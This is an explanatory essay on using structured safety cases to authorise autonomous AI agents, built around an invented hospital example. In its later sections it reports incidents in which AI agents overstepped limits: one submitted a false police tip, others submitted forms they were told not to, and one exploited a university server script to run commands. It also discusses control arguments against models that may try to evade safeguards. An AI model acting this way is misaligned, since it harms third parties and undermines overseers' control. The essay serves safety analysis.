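# Safety cases for authorising the deployment of autonomous AI agents

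## What a safety case is and how it is used to authorise a system

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Companies and public bodies write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways, military equipment and, more recently, self-driving cars, usually because someone with the power to refuse permission wants to read one before the system runs. An authorisation is that person's decision that the system may be used within stated limits. Since 2024, AI developers and government researchers have tried to apply the method to AI models, and it is now a candidate for deciding when an organisation may let an AI agent act with little human supervision.

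An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and software that let it carry out multi-step tasks and act on other systems. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and instructions. A developer trains and releases a model, and a deployer uses an agent in its own operations. Suppose a hospital wants an agent to read referral letters from family doctors, judge how urgent each one is and book the outpatient appointment, with no clerk checking the booking. The hospital is the deployer. The company that trained the model is the developer, and it may know nothing about the hospital.

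### Claims, arguments and evidence

AI researchers mostly borrow their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence. The ministry's Defence Standard 00-56 defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must be compelling, comprehensible and valid, and must establish that the system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's online safety guidance for equipment projects, repeats this definition.

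The definition has five parts. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the agent books urgent referrals as urgent". An argument is the reasoning that connects evidence, or smaller claims, to a larger claim. Evidence is material that a reader can check, such as test results, incident records, analyses, training logs and the written judgement of an expert. Context specifies the "given application" and the "given environment". For an agent, the context is its operating domain, meaning the tasks, users, permissions and conditions that the safety claim covers. An assumption is a statement that the case relies on but does not prove. The ministry's guidance advises projects to list assumptions separately and to have people with direct knowledge of the subject agree them early, well before anyone reviews the finished case.

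Whoever wants to run the system bears the burden of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe.

ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* ranks formal proof and repeatable measurement as the strongest arguments, followed by statistical estimates, then independent review, and finally indirect arguments that appeal to the process people followed or the competence of staff. Yet the ministry's list of the minimum evidence for any case includes the competence of people in key roles and proof that the safety management system works as defined. That system is the organisation's standing arrangements for finding hazards, assigning responsibility, monitoring and learning from incidents. So every case must include the kind of argument that the ministry trusts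 least. This is awkward for the hospital, because the safety of its agent may well depend on whether a clerk notices an odd booking and knows whom to ring.

In the ministry's usage, the safety case is the whole body of argument and evidence, kept up to date from the first design work to disposal. People rarely read all of it. They read and sign a safety case report, which summarises the case at one moment, such as the start of user trials or entry into service. The size varies enormously, and ASEMS gives a few pages for low-risk equipment and the requirements of a nuclear licence as the two extremes. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) adds that a safety case also represents a shared understanding of how people should manage safety, so a team that treats it purely as a document misses part of its purpose.

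### Hazard, risk and "as low as reasonably practicable"

Before anyone can argue that a system is "acceptably safe", they need to define the phrase, which safety engineers do using a small set of terms. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) restates the usual definitions for an AI audience, drawing partly on the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51. The examples here are from the invented hospital.

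| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The agent can mark an urgent cancer referral as routine. |
| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | The agent might misjudge one urgent letter in 2,000, and the patient might then start treatment months late. |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after the organisation has taken its safety measures | A nurse samples the routine bookings every evening, and a few misjudged letters still get past her. |
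| Duty holder | The person or organisation responsible for the risk, who decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it | The hospital's chief executive signs for the agent's use and answers for what it does. |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | The point at which reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth | The hospital declines to have a consultant reread every routine letter, because the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the harm avoided. |

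The word "grossly" matters in British law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer must avert a risk unless the money, time or trouble required is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A plain cost-benefit test would let the hospital stop as soon as a measure cost slightly more than it saved, but the British test requires it to go some way further. Nobody has fixed exactly how far. British regulators also treat some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefit.

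An ALARP claim is therefore about alternatives as well as the system, so the duty holder has to show which further measures it considered and why it rejected each one. Other safety cases use a numerical risk limit instead. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more that an AI system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Such a limit is easier to state than ALARP, but it is much harder to show that a new technology with no accident record meets it.

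Neither approach copes well with the most extreme harms that AI researchers discuss, although a hospital booking system does not raise this problem. Feakins and colleagues note that if a deployment carried even a negligible chance of ending human civilisation, the severity term would look infinite and outweigh the rest of the assessment. They suggest that ALARP eases this difficulty, but it is hard to see how it could do so alone, since no cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss.

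### An example in Goal Structuring Notation

A long argument in prose hides its gaps, so many engineers draw theirs. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s, is the common way of doing this in Britain. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains, defines six core elements. Claims are "goals" and go in rectangles. A "strategy", in a parallelogram, describes how smaller goals add up to a larger one. A "solution", in a circle, is a reference to a piece of evidence. The other three elements record context, assumptions and justifications. Written out as text, a fragment of the hospital's case might run:

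- Goal G1: The booking agent is acceptably safe to book outpatient appointments within domain D.
- Context C1: Domain D covers adult referral letters, with permission to read letters and write to the booking system.
- Strategy S1: Argument over every hazard that the hospital has identified.
- Goal G2: The risk of booking an urgent referral as routine is as low as reasonably practicable.
- Solution Sn1: Results of a three-month trial in which clerks checked every booking.

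Strategy S1 and goal G2 support G1, and Sn1 supports G2. A full case would have a goal like G2 for each hazard, and its author would be claiming that if all of those goals are true, G1 is too. Context C1 applies to everything beneath G1, so evidence from children's referrals would not belong anywhere in the argument. The rules forbid loops, so a claim cannot support itself, even indirectly. An author uses a hollow diamond to mark a goal they have not yet argued for, which keeps the gap visible.

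Laying the argument out this way makes it easier to challenge. Strategy S1 works only if the hospital has found all the credible hazards. In GSN that is an assumption, drawn as an oval with the letter A, and a reviewer would want to know who vouches for it. The link from Sn1 to G2 is weaker still. G2 is the claim that the hospital could not reasonably have done more. A trial can show how often the agent misjudged a letter, but an error rate cannot establish G2 without the hospital's record of the measures it rejected. Clerks also checked every booking during the trial and will not do so afterwards. If their corrections kept patients from harm, they account for part of the trial's good record.

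GSN lets readers raise these objections but does not answer them. SCSC states that using the notation does not show that an argument is true. ASEMS warns that a badly made diagram can give an unrealistic impression of rigour, and that readers find it harder to spot what an argument leaves out than to check what it contains. The ministry's guidance also objects to bare top-level claims such as "System X is acceptably safe", which it considers weaker than claims that name the operating concept within which the system is safe. G1 mentions domain D for this reason. An official review of the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft in 2006 found a more basic fault, which is that a case whose top-level claim is that the system is safe can assume its own conclusion.

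### Why regulators adopted the method

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces safety cases to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974, and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of safety cases in Britain to nuclear regulation in 1965.

The best-known legal requirement for safety cases followed the fire on the Piper Alpha offshore platform on 6 July 1988, in which 167 people died. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and his 1990 report recommended that the operator or owner of every offshore installation be required to prepare a safety case and submit it to the regulator for acceptance. The government accepted all his recommendations, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1996). The resulting Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations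 date from November 1992 and took effect on 31 May 1993.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is Britain's regulator of safety at work. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), each safety case had to demonstrate that adequate systems existed for managing health and safety, and that the operator had reduced, or would reduce, the risks to people from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. After 30 November 1995, it was unlawful to operate an installation without a case that HSE had accepted. New regulations replaced the 1992 regulations in April 2006 and, according to HSE's guidance, still implement Cullen's central recommendation.

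Cullen also wanted the law to set safety goals for operators. Offshore regulation had consisted largely of detailed rules about what operators had to install or do. The year after the fire, for example, the government required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines, which an inspector can check for in an afternoon. A goal-setting law lets the operator choose the means but requires it to show that the result is safe. The operator then has to think about its own platform, including dangers that no rule yet covers. Buhl and colleagues give the same reason for the general shift to goal-setting regulation across the energy, petrochemical and transport industries. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that design rules did not push companies to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively.

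Under goal-setting, the regulator must understand each argument instead of checking compliance with a rule, and the company must pay people to write the argument. HSE's evaluation put the industry's compliance costs to the end of 1995 at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. As part of the evaluation, researchers from Aberdeen University surveyed managers at 21 companies. Most of the managers supported the idea, though many also complained about the bureaucracy. Owners of drilling rigs doubted that rules written after a fire on a large production platform were very relevant to them, and one company resented writing separate cases for installations of identical design.

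The evaluation provides encouraging but rather thin evidence that the method works. Nine of the 21 companies said that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, while ten of the other twelve gave the main credit to Cullen's report. HSE also reported "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk", but the figures came from risk calculations in a limited number of the safety cases themselves. A fall in accidents would have been better evidence, but two years was too short to look for one. The managers' views on which changes mattered most are more informative for AI agents. Most thought the engineering modifications after Piper Alpha were important, but thought the changes in attitudes, procedures and safety management were more significant.

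Goal-based regulation still includes fixed rules. According to ASEMS, legislation contains absolute requirements alongside the duty to reduce risk, so a safety case has to show that the system meets both. Offshore operators could rely on a body of engineering standards when they argued that a measure was adequate. AI developers have much less to rely on. Feakins and colleagues list the lack of settled standards from which to derive specific safety requirements among the main difficulties in writing a safety case for advanced AI.

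### Test reports, system cards, checklists and certificates

Several other documents accompany an AI model or a machine, and any of them can pass for a safety case at a glance.

A model evaluation tests, under set conditions, what a model can do or tends to do. Its report is evidence, which would go in a circle at the bottom of the hospital's diagram. Someone still has to argue that the test score is relevant to referral letters. A developer publishes a system card with a model to describe its risks and the steps taken against them. Feakins and colleagues treat system cards as an implicit form of risk assessment, somewhat like the logs engineers use to track hazards. The reader of a card usually has to put the argument together, and the card cannot cover the hospital's harness or its clerks.

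A safety case is an argument that a system's risk is acceptable, whereas a compliance checklist records that people did certain things, such as testing the model, training the staff and writing the procedure. Buhl and colleagues treat this focus on outcomes as the defining feature of a safety case. They apply it to the safety frameworks in which AI companies set out how they will assess and limit dangerous capabilities. A developer that shows it has followed its own framework has only completed a checklist. To make a safety case, it must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

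A certificate records that an authority has approved something against its requirements. In the ministry's scheme, certificates are part of the evidence in the safety case. ASEMS states that complying with a regulator does not transfer the project's responsibility for safety to the regulator. A hospital that bought a certified agent would still have to argue that the certificate covered the hospital's own use of the agent.

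### What a case can authorise

Buhl and colleagues describe three stages in using a safety case: the developer writes it, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and it goes to the people who must decide. Approval can be conditional. A Ministry of Defence project may go ahead with "caveats", which are limits on use that compensate for missing information. The official who allows this must consider how to inform users of the limits, how to enforce them, and whether they might interact to make things worse. The hospital could, for instance, start by using its agent only for dermatology letters.

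A safety case informs a named person's decision on whether to use a system, and it may conclude that the system is not safe enough. ASEMS calls this a valid outcome and leaves the duty holder to decide whether to use the system anyway. If a risk remains unacceptable after every practicable measure, the decision goes to senior officers, and any agreement to run the risk must be in writing, with the reasons, such as overriding military necessity.

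For an AI system there are four decisions of this kind.

- Continuing a training run. The developer decides whether to go on making a model more capable. The people and systems exposed at this stage are mainly its own.
- Internal use. The developer lets its own staff work with the model, or lets agents built on it write code and run experiments inside the company, before anyone outside has access.
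- Public release. The developer opens the model to customers or to everyone. The case then has to hold for users whom the developer has never met and tasks that it did not foresee.
- Use by a deployer. An organisation such as the hospital sets an agent to a particular job, with its own permissions, staff and procedures.

Writers on AI often use "deployment" for all of the last three. Buhl and colleagues define it as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, which covers both the developer's launch and the hospital's use of the agent at its booking desk. These two decisions need different evidence. A developer can test a model against thousands of attempts at misuse, but those tests don't show whether the hospital's clerks read the agent's warnings. The hospital knows its clerks but cannot see how the developer trained the model.

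### How the idea reached AI developers

Safety engineers were already writing safety cases for narrow AI systems, especially highly autonomous ones, before anyone proposed them for large general-purpose models. That proposal gained support in 2024, when Joshua Clymer and colleagues introduced AI researchers to the safety case, which six British industries already used to present safety evidence. They also set out types of argument that a developer could make about a model. They focused on deployment decisions but noted that a developer could adapt the framework to decide whether to continue training.

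In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body then called the AI Safety Institute, quoted the Ministry of Defence definition and announced a programme of "sketches", partial cases that show what argument and evidence a given safety method would need. It named two companies whose policies already provided for something similar. Anthropic planned "affirmative cases" for more dangerous models, and Google DeepMind called for a safety case at one of its mitigation levels, tested by a red team, a group assigned to break the safeguards. AISI said that nobody could yet write a full case for models much more advanced than those of the day, because the necessary science did not exist.

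Later in 2024, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI published a paper on how developers and regulators could use safety cases. In November, AISI published a template for one part of a case, an argument that a model lacks the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks. Both drew on the use of safety cases in older industries, but Feakins and colleagues object that they borrowed from them only superficially. In those industries, work on the case starts with the first design decisions and continues until the system is scrapped. Much of the AI work, as they read it, instead tests a finished model and bases the safety argument on what the tests did not find. They compare this to calling an aircraft safe because it did not crash in testing.

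The objection is a reasonable criticism of the early papers, though AISI had anticipated part of it. AISI described the November template as a proof of concept that covered only some of the arguments a real case would need. It said a full case for a current system might also have to show that the organisation had an appropriate safety culture and that the relevant staff had the right knowledge and training.

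## What is being authorised: the model, the agent or its use by an organisation

The claim "the agent is safe" is unclear until somebody defines what counts as the agent. Safety engineers do this by drawing a system boundary around everything whose behaviour the safety case has to justify. Everything outside the boundary is the system's environment, and the case includes a description of it and assumptions about it. The operating domain is a separate choice, so two hospitals could draw the same boundary around the same agent and still need different safety cases because only one treats children.

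Suppose that the hospital with the booking agent also wants an agent to order medicines. The agent reads a patient's notes and the doctor's treatment plan, then places the order in the pharmacy system. It places 200 orders a day, and a pharmacist checks each one before dispatch. The hospital will tolerate one order in ten years that reaches a patient and does serious harm. Ten years at 200 orders a day comes to 730,000 orders, so the limit is 1 in 730,000 (all these numbers are invented). Whether the agent has to meet this limit unaided depends on whether the hospital is authorising the agent alone or the agent together with the pharmacist's check.

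### Three places to draw the boundary

| Boundary | What lies inside it | What "it is safe" then claims |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The trained model alone | Given a patient's notes, the model seldom proposes a dangerous order. |
| The agent | The model and its harness | The agent seldom places a dangerous order, and its account cannot do anything in the pharmacy system except place orders. |
| The hospital's use of the agent | The agent, the pharmacist, the doctors, their procedures and training, and the means of stopping the agent | At most 1 order in 730,000 seriously harms a patient. |

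A model on its own produces text, which causes harm only if someone or something acts on it. Claims about models that look purely technical therefore tend to include hidden assumptions about society. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* illustrates this with the fear that a model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon. This could happen only if the non-expert also had hostile intent, the resources to use the knowledge and access to the model.

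Authorising the harness along with the model covers most of what determines how much damage an error can do. The same model could draft an order for a doctor to sign or place the order itself. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI governance* lists the objective, prompts, memory, data, tools and credentials among the parts of an agentic system, and notes that changing any of them can change the risk even if the model stays the same. The article also distinguishes instructions from technical limits. If the hospital writes "never order opioids" in the agent's instructions, it needs test evidence of how often the model complies, whereas an engineer can check the agent's account to confirm that it cannot order opioids.

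However, permissions apply to one operation at a time, and harm often comes from several operations combined. In the student essay *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) argues that users authorise a task, the software checks each operation, and the damage appears only in the outcome. The medicine agent might order a normal dose of one drug on Monday and of another on Tuesday. Each order would pass a dose limit, even if the two drugs are dangerous together. The hospital's case therefore needs a claim about everything a patient is taking, so the boundary has to include whatever record holds that information.

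With the widest boundary the hospital can count the pharmacist's work towards the limit. Let *p* be the probability that the agent places an order that would seriously harm the patient, and *m* the fraction of those orders that the pharmacist fails to stop. The hospital needs *p* × *m* to be no more than 1/730,000. If it later stopped checking the orders, *m* would become 1 and the agent would have to meet the limit alone. (The formula leaves out harm that the check itself causes, for instance when an urgent order waits in a queue.)

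The value of *m* depends on the agent as well as the pharmacist, because it is the fraction missed of the errors that this agent makes, presented the way this agent presents them. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026) describes an analysis from the University of Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI. The researchers applied three hazard-analysis methods from older industries to a typical AI company, which they pieced together from public disclosures. They found that when a coding agent explains the work it hands over, the reviewer tends to go along with the stated intent, which makes the review less independent. This finding comes from analysing how the parts fit together, not from observing a particular company. Still, it's a good reason for the hospital not to multiply a *p* measured in one study by an *m* measured in another that used doctors'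 handwritten orders.

*Safety Cases* (2024), in which Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed the method to AI researchers, has a procedure for this. A developer divides the whole system into subsystems, such as an agent and a classifier that monitors its outputs. The developer then argues that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome on its own, and that interactions between subsystems are unlikely to cause one either. The hospital could treat the agent and the pharmacist as two subsystems. It would have the most difficulty with the argument about interactions, because methods for testing software reveal little about how a tired pharmacist reads a confident explanation.

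### The BIG argument

The most developed proposal for a safety case with the widest boundary is the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, by seven researchers at the University of York led by Ibrahim Habli. They wanted to show how separate pieces of work on AI safety fit into one argument.

A balanced argument treats safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy, fairness and people's control over their own lives, and justifies the trade-offs. For example, the medicine agent might meet its limit on average but could still be unfair if most of the remaining errors fell on patients whose notes came from another country. An integrated argument links the social, ethical and technical claims so that a reader can trace one to another. In the York example, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis might recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure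 is already high. The clinical claim that staff have controlled this hazard depends on the technical claim that the developers penalised such recommendations in training. A grounded argument follows established safety practice, in which engineers derive requirements from hazards.

The ethical argument is at the top of the diagram. It rests on the four usual principles of medical ethics (justice, doing good, avoiding harm and respect for autonomy), and its main claim is that the benefits, the remaining risk and the limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. One or more system safety arguments support it, each about an AI system in its physical and organisational setting. Each system argument is in turn supported by arguments about the AI models. A model may be purpose-specific, such as a network trained to spot pedestrians, or general-purpose, meaning it was built without the final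 system explicitly in mind. Developers often build purpose-specific models on top of general-purpose ones, and an optional link in the diagram covers that case.

Each level of this structure takes its requirements from the level above and supplies evidence to it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* gives the example of a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. The engineers therefore require the whole alert service to identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures, place each within 200 metres of its true location and report it within three hours of its start. A second hazard is a false alarm that sends crews to the wrong place, so the service may raise no more false alerts than an existing one, which averages 52 a month. After setting these requirements, the engineers work out what the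 network itself must achieve. For the medicine agent, the hospital would likewise divide the 1 in 730,000 between the agent and the pharmacist, turn the agent's share into a requirement on the model, and test the model against it.

The system argument also has to show that the system stays safe both inside and outside its defined operating context. Defining that context accurately takes fieldwork. In another York example, about drips in intensive care, the written procedure requires a nurse to have a prescription before giving a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may tell the nurse to go ahead and then write the prescription afterwards. An ordering agent that waited for an electronic prescription would follow the procedure but delay the treatment. If the hospital had defined the operating context from the procedure manual, its safety case would not reflect how the ward actually works.

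The York researchers present their diagram as a template and mark its modules as undeveloped, so it gives the hospital a list of things to argue and an order in which to argue them. The strength of the finished case depends on what goes into the modules. The wildfire detector is an easy example because it has one job and people can check whether there was a fire. Connecting a system argument to a general-purpose model is much harder, and usually two different organisations have to do it.

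### How a developer's case supports a deployer's

In principle the two cases fit together as a chain of three claims.

1. The developer argues that if a deployer keeps to conditions *C*, the model will have property *P*.
2. The hospital argues that it keeps to conditions *C*.
3. The hospital argues that property *P*, together with its own controls, keeps seriously harmful orders within 1 in 730,000.

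Property *P* is the developer's guarantee, and *C* is its conditions of use. For the medicine agent, *C* might specify the model version, require notes in English and cap their length. *P* might be a limit on how often the model proposes a drug that the notes list as an allergy. The developer has the evidence for the first claim and the hospital has it for the second, so neither needs to see everything the other holds. In England's health service, a pair of standards already divides the work between manufacturers and users of health software in roughly this way.

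Developers today mostly publish conditions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force from 12 November, contains prohibitions that apply to everyone, requirements for uses with a higher risk of harm to individuals, and further guidelines for certain uses, including agents. Anthropic monitors its customers' use and may suspend those that break the rules. These conditions are serious, but a hospital could meet all of them and still have no figure for how often the model orders the wrong medicine, and without *P* the third claim is unsupported.

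The scheme is hard to apply to general-purpose models. The company that trained the model may never have tested it on medicine orders, in which case it cannot honestly give the guarantee that the hospital wants. It could forbid that use, or it could offer guarantees that do not depend on the task, for example that it will give notice before changing the model, or that the model resists instructions hidden in documents at a measured rate. Even that rate may not hold for discharge letters if it was measured on web pages. The hospital then has to produce the missing evidence by testing the model on its own records.

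The scheme still works here, because a buyer can test what a supplier will not vouch for, with drug orders as with I-beams. But much of the work moves to the buyer, which has less expertise and cannot see how the model was trained. A developer that releases a model to everyone also has no single context to argue about, so it can write only the first claim of somebody else's safety case.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

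An incident in July 2026 shows how an operating domain can fail even when one company is both developer and deployer. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder, on a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips. The agent wrote in the tip form that it recalled "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and submitted the form. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page described no suspect, and the agent left the optional name and contact fields blank.

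According to Anthropic's account, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions barred the agent from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and submitting anything "destructive", but did not forbid it to submit forms. The false tip went to spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, calls the real-world impact of this and similar cases "minimal". The police took it more seriously and objected that they had heard nothing until 7 October.

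Anthropic thought, based on the transcript, that the agent was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone. It is hard to point to a rule the agent broke. The word "destructive" more naturally suggests deleting files, though it might cover a false murder tip. The operating domain consisted of a very broad task, the live web and five prohibitions, and the harmful act fell inside it. A safety case that showed perfect compliance with the instructions would have been true but would not have prevented the tip.

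In two other cases from the same investigation, by contrast, the agent did something that its domain excluded. In one, as Search Engine Journal reports, Anthropic had told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. In the other, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed the copy by accident. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and a hospital could use them to decide what to test for. The police tip calls for different work, because nobody had written a rule that covered it, and testing whether an agent follows its instructions would not reveal that the rule was missing.

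Adding "do not submit forms" to the list would have stopped this tip, but the designers could still have forgotten to prohibit other acts. The hospital has the same problem if it forbids its agent to order opioids, order for children or change an existing order, since the agent could still cancel one. A list of permitted acts is safer than a list of prohibited ones because the agent is then forbidden to do anything the hospital forgets to list. Such a list might have allowed the web agent to read any page but submit forms only on copies that Anthropic controlled.

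Anthropic's remedy went further by cutting all its internal evaluations off from the live internet, which replaced a rule the model had to interpret with a limit on what it could reach. It is also modifying its training, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Customers whose agents need the web cannot cut them off in this way. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's essay, reports Anthropic's view that clearer scope might have avoided some of the failures, and its admission that ambiguous tasks are common in Claude's everyday use.

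The tip ended up in the police's spam folder, which was outside any boundary Anthropic could have drawn, and police officials did not explain why it went there. Anthropic could not have counted the folder as a safety measure beforehand, and the harmless outcome is not evidence that the arrangement was safe.

### An authorisation profile for each deployment

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes a document that would require organisations to address some of these questions explicitly. The Agent Capability and Authorization Profile is a written authorisation for one agent, or one group of agents working together, in one defined workflow. According to the paper, organisations can increasingly describe what an agent is able to do but have no consistent way to decide what it is allowed to do. The profile records the agent's scope,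 operating context, authority, controls, required evidence and accountable owners, and how often they must reauthorise it.

The Forum separates autonomy from authority. Autonomy is how far the agent works out for itself how to reach an objective. Authority is what the agent is permitted to do, such as read, write, communicate or make payments, and includes any power to speak for the organisation or commit it to something. The medicine agent would have modest autonomy but dangerous authority. The web agent had a lot of autonomy, and its designers apparently had not thought of submitting a form as using authority.

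For every deployment, named people must define the agent's role, grant its authority, accept the risk, supervise events with serious consequences and approve material changes. The operating context must list the workflow, users, systems, types of data and legal jurisdictions. For "randomly selected web pages", nobody could have named the systems, which would have been a useful warning.

A completed profile records what an agent is permitted to do, but somebody still has to argue that those permissions are acceptably safe. A safety case can make that argument, and the "required evidence" entry is the natural place to attach it. The hospital would also need to consider its profiles together, because the Forum warns that many agents may share one model, so that a single weakness affects them all at once. If the booking agent and the medicine agent ran on the same model, a fault in it could send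 a patient to the wrong clinic and order the wrong drug there. The Forum advises starting with work in which errors are minor and reversible. By that standard, the hospital should start with appointments and leave medicines for later.

### Long's argument about highly capable agents

All of this assumes that somebody can draw the boundary. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, published in November, Long (2026) doubts that anyone can do so for the most capable systems. Austin Long is a doctoral student among the safety researchers at York, where the BIG argument was developed.

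1. Safety assurance begins with a system boundary. Designers usually put inside it the parts of the world that they control.
2. A boundary that is too small leaves out things for which the designers are responsible, and nobody deals with those risks. One that is too big makes the designers answer for risks that they cannot control.
3. The safety claim then holds only under stated environmental conditions, and usually only for intended use, with deliberate attack set aside.
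4. Anyone who tries to apply these steps to a highly capable AI system runs at once into unsolved scientific problems.
5. Those problems are the ones that researchers study in agent foundations, a theoretical field that asks, among other things, what an agent is and how it differs from its surroundings.

Long concludes that it is unclear how to apply safety engineering methods to advanced AI, or whether they work there. The argument depends mainly on its fourth premise. The first three describe ordinary practice, and few engineers would dispute them.

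One of Anthropic's incidents gives it some support. Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Haiku, hit an error while using a university's public analysis tool. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy files including the script's own code, and spotted a flaw in that code that let it run commands. It then finished its calculations on the server. Any engineer would have counted that server as part of the environment before the run, but it became part of the machinery doing the work. The designers did not control the server but their system did, so it is unclear how the rule in the first premise applies. The third premise has a similar weakness. Setting deliberate attack aside makes sense when attackers are outsiders, but here the system itself carried out the intrusion during an ordinary task.

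The best reply from safety engineering is that an organisation can limit what an agent does without a theory of what an agent is. Engineers write safety cases for power stations without needing one for nuclear fission in general. The hospital needs to know which orders can leave the pharmacy system, but it does not need to define the exact boundary of the medicine agent. It can control those orders by giving the agent an account that reaches only that system, with a fixed list of drugs and a dose limit in conventional software. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* describes the same approach in aviation, where a monitor constrains the output of an AI component that stabilises a drone, or switches to a simpler controller when performance drops. The argument can then rest largely on parts that engineers understand, so the model has to meet less demanding requirements.

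This answers Long for the medicine agent and many other useful agents. It has two weak points. The barriers must hold against a system that may search for ways around them, whereas a hospital dose limit has traditionally had to cope with mistakes. The monitor must also recognise a bad output. The York researchers concede that this is difficult even for an image classifier, since nobody supplies the right answer while it is running, and it is harder still when the output is a piece of research or a week's work on someone's computer systems.

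Whether the reply applies to an agent therefore depends on how much authority the agent has. When an organisation can list the permitted acts and enforce the list outside the model, the boundary is an engineering decision. No such list exists for an agent with a general instruction, access to the open internet and the ability to write and run its own code, so Long's fourth premise seems right for that agent.

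## What model evaluations can support

A dose limit or a restricted account protects patients only while the agent stays within it. The agent might do so because it lacks the skill to get out, because a safeguard would stop it, or because people can rely on it not to try. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues divide arguments about AI models along these lines, and each type of argument needs its own kind of evaluation.

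### Inability, control and trustworthiness

An inability argument is that a model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with plenty of computing power and nobody watching. Testers support it by setting tasks that stand in for the harm and showing that the model fails them. A control argument is that the model could not cause the harm with the existing safeguards in place, so testers attack the safeguards. The cautious approach is to design and test safeguards as if the model were trying to get past them. A trustworthiness argument is that, although the model could do serious damage, it won't, because it has behaved as intended across a wide variety of tests and will continue to do so in use.

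Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control and then on trustworthiness as models became more capable. (They also describe a fourth type, deference, in which credible AI advisers vouch for other AI systems.)

The hospital can't make an inability argument about wrong medicine orders, because any agent that can order the right drug can also order the wrong one. Its main claim is that dangerous orders are rare, which is a trustworthiness claim, though it concerns the agent's competence more than its intentions. The hospital still has a stake in developers' arguments that the agent is unable to carry out cyberattacks. The agent's account reaches only the pharmacy system, but this restriction is much weaker if the agent can break into the rest of the network.

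### The cyber inability template

The template that AISI published in November 2024 is the most detailed inability argument for a single kind of harm. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to add unacceptably to cyber risk. They use Claims Arguments Evidence, a notation with fewer symbols than GSN. In simplified form, their argument runs from the top claim to the evidence like this:

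1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It poses no such risk through known kinds of attack, and the developer can detect new kinds and respond to them.
3. Among known kinds, it does not make even the easiest harmful attacks possible. For example, it can't help a technical non-expert to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could.
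4. On practice tasks that stand in for this work, the non-expert with the model does not reach the apprentice's score.
5. The test results show this, and the testers got the best performance out of the model that the argument requires.

Tests cannot cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the second half of claim 2 relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case and a plan for taking the model offline. The template also records defeaters, which are specific reasons for doubting a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. One defeater here is that harm might spread faster than the developer could respond. Another is that the developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product. If the developer has published the model for download, it cannot withdraw the copies.

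Claim 3 depends on a list of attackers, methods and targets. The developer tests the easiest combinations, assuming that a model that fails at those is unlikely to manage harder ones. This assumption may be less reliable for models than for human trainees, who usually learn simple things first. The list may also be incomplete, because governments keep some methods of attack secret.

The practice tasks in claim 4 are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. They are easy to grade because the solver either finds the string or does not. The developer must show that success in the exercises predicts success in real attacks, and that it has set the apprentice's threshold correctly. Ideally it would have people of both skill levels try the tasks, though volunteers in a study may lack a real attacker's determination. Evaluators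 under commercial pressure might also choose tasks on which the model performs poorly.

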